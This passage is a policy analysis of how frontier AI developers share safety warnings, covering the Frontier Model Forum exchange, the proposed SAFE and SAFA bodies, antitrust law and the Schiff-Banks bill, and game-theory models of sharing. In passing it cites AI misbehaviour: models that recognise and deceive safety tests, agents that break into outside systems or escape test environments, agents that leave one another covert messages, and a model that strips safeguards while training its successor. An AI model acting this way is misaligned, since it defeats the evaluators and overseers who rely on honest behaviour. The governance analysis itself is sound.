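In May the FMF wrote that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across member companies, but it did not describe any. It has published summaries of the agreement but not the text. It also hasn't disclosed how many warnings members have sent, which companies sent them, or how long they waited to send them. The FMF calls the agreement voluntary, so members probably have no duty to share, but outsiders can't tell whether a member faces any penalty for misusing a rival's information.

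Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the sharing works. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), likewise described its implementation and use as unclear. Both sources predate the 2026 updates from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which describe the permitted uses and little else. In May 2026 the FMF promised more updates over the coming months, but its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July, contains no later report on the exchange.

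The July incidents are the only events that outsiders can compare with the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it 16 months earlier, but neither has mentioned using it.

### Why the agreement is narrow and confidential

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that a narrow agreement brings together the people who can fix a problem. Experts on biological misuse at six companies can immediately use the jailbreaks they share with one another, whereas a general forum would send these experts too much material without context. The FMF also says it chose risks that existing channels for more general AI problems handle badly.

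The agreement limits warnings by subject, but a limit by severity would also keep out trivial jailbreaks. Members could agree to share any finding above a certain level of seriousness, including a bad case of deception. They have already shown with their scale for hacking safeguards that they can rate severity together.

Confidentiality encourages sharing because companies will disclose less if they expect regulators to penalize them, others to sue them, or competitors to use the disclosure in advertising. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers. These are good reasons to keep the warnings themselves private, but weak reasons to withhold the total number of warnings or the typical delay, which would help neither attackers nor rivals. Without such figures, outsiders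 cannot tell how actively companies use an exchange.

Felstead praises the FMF but considers it better suited to high-level principles, joint policy work and some sharing. He argues that direct relationships between developers can support binding commitments and a closer exchange of expertise, and he lists disclosing incidents and near misses as a separate form of cooperation. Direct agreements would allow more detailed sharing, but each would cover only the companies that signed it.

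### An alternative based on incidents

Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is drafting rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters an outside system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses and keep the prompts, logs and credentials involved.

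A member would warn the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an account of the repairs within 90 days. Members would have to report an incident even if the model had mistaken the target for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did in their first three break-ins.

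Under these rules, SAFE would have received similar reports from several developers last summer and could have told the whole industry about the common cause. If the reporting period had started when Irregular told Google in late July, Google would have had to report publicly by late August, about three weeks before it confirmed its case. But SAFE would miss much of what the FMF covers, such as a new jailbreak or a worrying test result that has not led to an incident.

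SAFE also offers no safe harbour, which would promise that a company's report will not count against it. A member's frank account of a break-in could therefore be used against it in court. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback", but the proposal was then still a draft open for comment, and no company had yet had to report anything under it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

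Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a third body, which could set rules for incident reports across the industry. The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA is a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

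Hassabis was mainly concerned with testing. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would check them for dangerous hacking and biology skills and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

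Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but they wouldn't be required to report incidents to one another, and the body wouldn't be required to pass on what it learned. A tester that examined every leading model would see which weaknesses the models had in common, but its confidentiality rules would determine whether it could tell anyone, as METR's do.

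Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and claimed that other leading developers broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The Trump administration considered a version under the SEC, which Kahn describes as the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulators.

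That version stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

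The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

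李 gives a detailed summary of that report in Chinese in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how to divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing.

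How useful the incident rules are to competitors depends on who receives the reports, which is unclear from the published accounts. If developers report only to SAFA, their rivals learn nothing until SAFA shares the lessons. Public reports would inform rivals directly but give attackers the same information. Common definitions would help in either case.

The FINRA model may also discourage candour. FINRA investigates and fines brokers, which gives them good reason to be careful about what they tell it. SAFA's planners have not set out its enforcement powers. Developers may report only what they must if SAFA can punish them, but without such powers it would lack the legal authority behind FINRA's rules, and developers could ignore its reporting standards whenever they became inconvenient.

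FINRA's record gives some reason to doubt that an industry-funded body will be strict. Kahn cites the consultancy SLCG, which found that FINRA had not applied its new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year, although by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start for pragmatic reasons but wants a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory, with independent audits.

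Other critics worry more about who will be left out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The membership rules were unsettled in September. According to 李, the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If SAFA circulated incident reports only among the companies it evaluates, the reports would at first not reach Meta, which belongs to the FMF and is covered by its existing agreement.

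By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch, its chief executive or a draft of its incident-reporting rules.

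## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from warning each other?

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree on. In the United States, it almost certainly lets one AI developer tell another about a dangerous flaw, but a joint decision to delay a release could well violate it. Neither courts nor agencies have said when warnings between AI developers would become illegal, so cautious company lawyers avoid anything that might come close to a violation. Some developers want the government to clarify what is allowed, while critics suspect them of seeking legal protection for limiting competition.

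### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to hold back a model has made no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two ways courts judge agreements. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", meaning companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

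Companies can break antitrust law by exchanging information, even if they agree on nothing else. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), cardboard box makers had told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the exchange tended to stabilise prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who checked prices with one another, the Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal. Some make a market work better, so judges should look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

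In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee sued oil companies that had shared figures on what they paid their professional staff, because she believed this held salaries down. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead and said that an exchange of information is more suspicious when a few companies dominate the market and when the information is current, specific and hidden from the public.

A useful safety warning has all the features on the list in *Todd*, which the court drew up for exchanges of pay data. Few companies train the leading models, and a rival needs to hear quickly, privately and exactly what went wrong. A lawyer who works through the list will therefore find plenty to worry about. But a warning differs from pay or price data in its subject. A company that knows its rivals' prices can more easily stop undercutting them, whereas knowing that a rival's model deceives its testers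 does not help anyone to charge more.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. As Felstead recounts, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the judges would not make an exception for an industry that considered competition too risky. A plain warning does not need that defence, because it leaves both companies free to compete. Helping a rival make a better product also counts in the warning's favour under the rule of reason.

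The penalties still make lawyers careful. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal agencies see nothing wrong.

### Three messages

Take again the case of Developer A, whose model recognises safety tests. A could write to Developer B about this in three ways.

A takes very little antitrust risk by telling B that a flaw exists. The warning gives B a reason to check its own model sooner, which is good for B's customers. Anyone suing for damages would have to show harm from weakened competition, such as higher prices, and would struggle to trace that harm to a note about tests. A's note is similar to the information about cyberattacks and weak points that the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, planned to exchange. In 2000 the Justice Department told the institute that it did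 not intend to challenge the plan.

The antitrust risk comes from what A's engineer might add to the warning. If she mentions that the flaw has delayed A's next release until March, B learns that it can slow down or raise its prices until then. If she names two customers who have complained, B's sales staff know which customers to approach. B needs neither fact to check its tests, so A's lawyers can remove both and approve the rest.

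Telling B how A fixed a problem is also fairly safe. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason. The Act can also limit a plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. The antitrust risk arises if A and B agree that the fix is good enough, and that neither will use a better one or advertise that its model is safer. B must remain free to reject A's fix, improve on it and advertise the result.

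It is dangerous for developer A to tell developer B, "We will delay release if you do," because a yes from B would complete an agreement to limit output. A may be in trouble even if B refuses, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against companies over invitations to collude that nobody accepted.

Some AI safety proposals would require something close to this message. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have suggested that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify the others, who would then stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a formal commitment to do so could be illegal per se. An arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although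 one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. He also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

The same warning about a flaw can be harmless or part of an illegal scheme, depending on the setting. If one developer warns another and each then decides alone to postpone its model, they have made no agreement. But if the same people exchange warnings every month and both companies repeatedly delay releases at the same time, a plaintiff could ask a jury to infer that they agreed to the delays. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping anyone who sets release dates out of the exchange.

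### When technical cooperation covered collusion

The car industry has twice given regulators reason to distrust joint work on safety and pollution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association. The companies had agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on agreed dates, so no company had to fear that a rival would offer a cleaner car first. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt, and the settlement restricted their exchange of unpublished technical information about emission controls.

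In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for a similar arrangement. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine because it reported the others. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from the companies met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and reassured one another that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a cartel even though the companies had not fixed prices.

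Both groups shared a remedy and also removed the reward for improving on it. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on how many jailbreaks a filter may let through and promising not to aim lower. But the Commission told the car makers that they could standardise the filler neck of the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. Those projects left each company free to build a cleaner car, just as a developer that is warned about a jailbreak remains free to build a stronger filter.

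These cases also explain why many antitrust specialists dislike exemptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from experts across the political spectrum on whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. Delays raise much harder legal questions than warnings do, so these experts would presumably see even less need for an exemption for warnings alone.

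### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Companies used to have more official guidance. In a set of statements on health care, the Justice Department and the FTC described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages, and other industries also used it as a rule of thumb. The agencies would normally not challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July.

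In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The majority considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

The loss of this guidance made less difference to safety warnings than it might seem. An urgent warning about one company's model could never have met a rule that required old, combined data. The 2000 guidelines had a safety zone for competitors with no more than 20% of a market between them, and the leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies analysed joint research and acknowledged its benefits. Without them, a company lawyer has to rely on court decisions from other industries, in cases about boxes, plasterboard and salaries.

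In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines on collaboration should contain. Several respondents, including the research organisation RAND, urged them to address AI safety, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from experts who were still calling for such guidance.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of its plans, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these often take months, which is too long for an engineer who has just found a flaw. But companies with a standing arrangement, such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), can wait, and one favourable letter could cover every later warning of the same kind. Just Security also considers the cooperative research act generally unavailable because researchers'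 contacts are too informal. That objection is fair for two engineers at different companies who want to talk, but weaker for six companies that already have a contract.

Guidance describes what the federal agencies intend to do, but it cannot stop a customer or a state from suing.

### Distillation as a test case

If antitrust fears keep AI developers from warning each other, the clearest evidence should come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale without permission. All the American companies lose if it succeeds, so they have a strong commercial reason to help one another.

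Developers also need one another's data to detect model copying. A company that copies models can spread its questions over thousands of accounts at several developers, so no single developer sees enough to be sure. Just Security cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of data that developers could usefully compare. The list includes signs of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns in their behaviour, and hashed prompts, which are digital fingerprints that show whether two companies received the same question without revealing it.

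Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. In spoken remarks quoted by Just Security, he said that antitrust law had made FMF members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

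Yet in April, news reports had described FMF members exchanging methods of detecting distillation. The two accounts can both be true if the members discussed how to recognise distillation but did not plan a joint response. Meserole made the same distinction, saying that members talked cautiously about identification and did not discuss countermeasures at all.

Antitrust law gives developers a good reason to stop at sharing methods of spotting suspicious accounts, and not to agree on a joint response. Those methods are similar to the security information that power companies exchanged. In a joint response, several developers could refuse to serve the same customers, which looks like a boycott. They could also all restrict new models to trusted partners for a few months, to keep a Chinese developer from copying whichever model came out first. Just Security acknowledges that this restriction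 could resemble a limit on output. Either step would hurt competitors of the American developers.

Distillation is therefore good evidence that legal caution can stop companies from discussing something they want to discuss, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary safety warnings. Telling a rival to check whether its test machines are online doesn't exclude anyone from the market or restrict anyone's output. The FMF's members managed to discuss detection despite their caution, so they should find it easier to give a warning like that.

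### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber of Congress introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, led it in the Senate. The Senate text would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information and assistance about six "covered" risks, or when they agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those risks.

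| Covered risk, in short | A warning that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with a significant threat to national security | A list of accounts that seem to be copying a model |
| Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a virus |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A test in which an agent disabled the controls of a power grid |
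| A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, evaluate, contain or switch off an AI system | Agents that escape from a sealed test environment |
| AI that improves AI in a way that creates one of the risks above | A model that removes safeguards while training its successor |
| Weakness to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | A backdoor in a widely used set of training data |

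The fourth risk covers findings that don't fit neatly into the FMF's categories. It includes deceptive and evasive activity, and it mentions the ability of evaluators to evaluate. A's model that recognises safety tests could well qualify, and so could the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May. But the loss of control has to be "substantial". A model that invents a few earnings figures probably doesn't meet that threshold, and a company would have to decide whether it did before anyone understood the problem.

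A company would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill would allow an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes, but that may still be too strict for some useful exchanges. If a fix makes a model both safer and more pleasant to use, a plaintiff will argue that the second benefit was substantial. The company receiving the information would need internal controls to limit other uses, much as the FMF's agreement already restricts what members do with a warning.

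The exemption would work as a defence in court, where the company would have to prove that it more likely than not met the conditions. Even if it won, it might first have to face a lawsuit, hand over its emails and pay its lawyers. The bill would go further than agency guidance by covering state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones, because it borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cybersecurity law on which its sponsors modelled it. It would offer no protection in Europe, where the same companies also compete.

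Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for an answer. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn that several developers had agreed to hold back their models.

The text prohibits using information exchanges to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts or trade data on prices and costs. In the distillation case, developers could exchange lists of suspicious accounts, but the ban on boycotts might apply if they agreed to close those accounts together. They could instead try to treat the closures as a joint limit on the "use" of AI, and give notice.

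The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect companies if they failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint pause might increase those risks by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

An earlier version, which Schiff and Banks offered on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, gave the Attorney General more power (Congressional Record, 2026). Companies could lose their protection if the Attorney General "determines" that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. A developer out of favour with the administration would have had little reason to rely on that protection. The later bill leaves the decision to a court.

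### The defence bill and the dispute over exemptions

Schiff and Banks attached their proposal to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. What happened next is unclear. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cited an unnamed person as saying that the proposal had become part of the bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. The headline's "sought to add" suggests that the exemption had since met difficulties.

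By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate version was still the Armed Services Committee's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. No exemption for AI developers was known to have become law by early December.

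By then the debate had moved from sharing warnings to slowing development. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development and for permission for competitors to coordinate it. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, citing the airlines as a precedent. The two companies disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because Amodei wanted to slow development and Lehane was talking about safety work that had already been under way for several weeks. A lawyer could reasonably approve that safety work but refuse to approve a coordinated slowdown.

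Ferguson gave his view on the day Lehane spoke, stressing that it was a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Regulations can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption would let those already in it stop competing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Since Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, he may be more open to new guidance than to an exemption.

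Some of the companies' critics on the left agreed with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it withdrew the guidelines, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies are already free to do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

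The bill's supporters reply that this legal latitude is useless if company lawyers won't let employees use it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not cooperating more. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI expected legal departments to block most contact between ordinary staff at different companies. The article is not neutral, since its writers had drafted a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Employees speaking off the record may also find it easier to blame a lawyer than to admit that their company did not want to help a rival. But the complaint is plausible, especially for small developers that cannot afford a long legal review.

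### How much silence the law explains

Antitrust law convincingly explains why AI developers have not paused jointly or responded jointly to distillation, but it does not explain well why they would stay silent about a flaw. No court in the cases above punished companies for telling one another that a product was dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic needed no exemption to test each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests that the two companies may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. If so, the law limited their cooperation but did not prevent it.

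Caution fills much of the gap between what the law forbids and what companies do. A lawyer compares the legal risk of a warning with what the company gains from sending it. Suppose the chance of losing a lawsuit over a warning is one in 10,000, and the damage would come to $200 million before a court tripled it. These figures are invented, but they give an expected cost of

3 × 0.0001 × $200 million = $60,000,

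plus legal fees. A company that expects a rival's help against distillation to save it millions will accept that cost. A company that gains nothing from warning a rival will refuse, and can honestly say that its lawyers advised against it. Clearer law would lower the cost, but it would not create a reason to send the warning.

Public disclosure can help tell the two explanations apart. A developer that publishes a warning, without hinting at prices or inviting rivals to hold back, makes no agreement with anyone and runs hardly any antitrust risk. If antitrust law were the main obstacle, developers would publish warnings readily even if they avoided sharing them privately. But in 2026 they were often slow to disclose publicly too, as OpenAI was about the German wiki, Google about its break-ins and Anthropic about its training mistakes. Fear of other lawsuits, embarrassment or a wish to finish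 investigating could explain these delays, and an antitrust exemption would remove none of those causes.

The test works less well for findings too dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that helps with weapons. A private channel may be the only safe way to share these, and legal delay does real harm. The FMF's members already have an agreement that covers jailbreaks, so antitrust law now gives those six companies little reason to stay silent about them. A developer outside the FMF would have to start the legal work from the beginning, and a warning might be useful for only a few days.

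## If the law allowed it, would a developer want to tell its rivals?

A developer that warns a rival bears the burden of doing so, while much of the benefit goes to the rival. It may still want to send the warning because an accident at the rival would hurt it too, or because it hopes for useful warnings in return. A simple model helps show when those reasons are strong enough.

### A model with two developers

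This illustrative model uses invented numbers. In each round, Developer A and Developer B each discover a flaw that the other's AI model may also have. The sender loses c by telling the other company, where c covers lost secrets, legal risk and staff time. The recipient gains b, because it can fix its own AI model sooner. The sender also saves s, because the warning makes an accident at the recipient less likely, and such an accident could frighten customers away from all AI products or lead to harsh new laws.

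Suppose c = 10, b = 8 and s = 6. A's warning is then worth 14 to the two companies together and costs A 10 to send. But A receives 6 of the 14, so it loses 4 by sending the warning. A's result for the round depends on what both companies do.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4 | −4 |
| A withholds | 8 | 0 |

A does better by 4 if it withholds, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so neither shares and both get 0, although both would get 4 if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a developer shares only if s exceeds c.

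But developers deal with each other more than once. Suppose A and B share in every round until one catches the other withholding, and then stop for good. Let d be the weight that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one, and q the chance that the other company notices a withheld warning. A company that withholds once saves c − s immediately. If the other notices, it loses b + s − c in every later round. Sharing therefore lasts when

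c − s ≤ dq(b + s − c)/(1 − d).

With the numbers above, d must be at least 1/(1 + q). That is 0.5 if the other company always notices, and about 0.83 if it notices one time in five. If d is the chance of another round, the companies must expect about two rounds in total in the first case and six in the second.

AI developers are probably closer to the hard case. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed in February 2026 that it had thrown away three days of training, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known in May that its agents were leaving messages in the company's own software store.

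Mistaken suspicions make sharing even harder to sustain. Suppose A and B notice real withholding one time in five. If they also break off by mistake in 5% of the rounds when both were honest, d has to be at least 0.91. If they do so in 10% of those rounds, no amount of patience is enough.

More forgiving rules can help companies keep sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, studied companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks but cannot perfectly judge one another's honesty. They proved that such companies can sustain almost full disclosure if they are patient enough. In their two-company example, a company under suspicion gives up some of its future benefits to the other, so a false accusation does not end the exchange. The evidence of honesty could come from an independent body that rates each company's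 reports, or from a platform where companies say whom they suspect. The proof does not establish that real companies are patient enough.

AI developers have a particular reason to be impatient if they believe one of them will soon win a decisive lead. A company that expects to win within two rounds loses little if its rivals stop sharing with it. If everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to share in that round. That removes the reason to share in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

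The model also assumes that both companies have the same amount to share. If B finds a flaw only every second round while A finds one every round, A sends two warnings for each one it receives, and its average gain from the exchange is 0.5 × 8 + 6 − 10 = 0. The company with the best safety team may therefore be the first to leave.

### Does a rival's accident hurt or help?

Economists took up this problem when the US government was encouraging companies to form information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of their knowledge to share. If an outside body could enforce sharing, both would save money. By the formula for the simplest case, if each company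 would spend $10 million alone and both had to share half of what they learn, each would spend about $6.7 million and be as safe as before.

But if the companies choose for themselves how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Although sending information has no direct cost in this model, a company that learns more from its partner spends less on its own security and then has less to share in return.

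An AI developer might similarly do less testing of its own if it could rely on rivals' warnings. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, sharing leads a company to cut its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still benefits overall because its savings exceed the extra losses. That calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, who could suffer much of the damage from an AI accident.

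Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, when one company shares more, the other responds by sharing more and investing more in security. Companies also share more when customers see their products as close substitutes, even though close competitors have the most to lose to each other. When company A shares information, company B's product becomes more attractive, so B can raise its price, and A can then raise its own. Customers therefore pay for part of the cooperation through higher prices, which may raise antitrust concerns.

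The two results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about s. Gordon and colleagues deliberately assume that a breach at one company does not affect the other's profits, so s is zero. They acknowledge that a company that profits from a rival's breach has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that sharing reassures customers about the recipient's product, which eventually benefits the sender through higher prices. When they assume instead that sharing puts those customers off, neither company shares anything.

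Whether an AI developer would want to warn its rivals depends on what kind of accident the warning could prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies have a shared interest in avoiding an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because the whole industry depends on public trust. But it predicts that purely self-interested companies will leave prevention to one another.

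*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a higher-stakes case, in which a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them. Then s would be as large as b, and a warning worth more than 10 to each company would be worth sending even if rivals sent nothing back.

At the other extreme, a model that invents earnings figures may send its maker's customers to a competitor, which makes s negative. If s is −3, a warning costs 10 and is worth only 5 to the two companies together, so they would not share it however patient they were. Self-interested companies therefore have more reason to warn each other about spectacular dangers than about ordinary unreliability, even though the same tendency to deceive may cause both.

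Developers do not count all the harm, even from catastrophes. In a paper mainly about how fast companies develop AI, Gan points out that each company bears only part of the danger it adds. Companies do not count losses to the public at all. Sending a warning can therefore be well worth it for society even when b + s is less than c.

### What makes a warning expensive

To show a rival how a model cheated, a developer may have to reveal its tests, its training methods and what the model can do. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, calls withholding such knowledge for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". A company might do this to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its rivals when laws tighten. It might also hide a safety method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it.

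The essay calls itself partly speculative and says that lack of time probably explains most unpublished safety research. Its evidence about AI developers is mixed. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers said their company was generally willing to publish, though one mentioned the effort it takes. The essay cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

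The evidence from self-driving cars is more direct. In a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the essay describes, employees saw safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors rather than something to share for the public good. One called data "the new gold" because the first company to find solutions would be the first to reach the market.

Some safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of scalable oversight, or supervising models on work that people cannot easily check. Better supervision can also make a model more useful, so a developer that shares its method may strengthen its competitors. But many warnings, such as the one about test machines with internet access, reveal no such method.

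In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A warning to a rival is a dated record that both the sender and the recipient knew about a flaw, and lawyers for an injured customer could use it. Legal risk can therefore lower b as well as raise c, because B's lawyers may prefer not to receive a warning that B might fail to act on. Staying silent doesn't remove the risk for A, though, because its own test logs already show what it knew, and a jury may think worse of a company that knew and told nobody.

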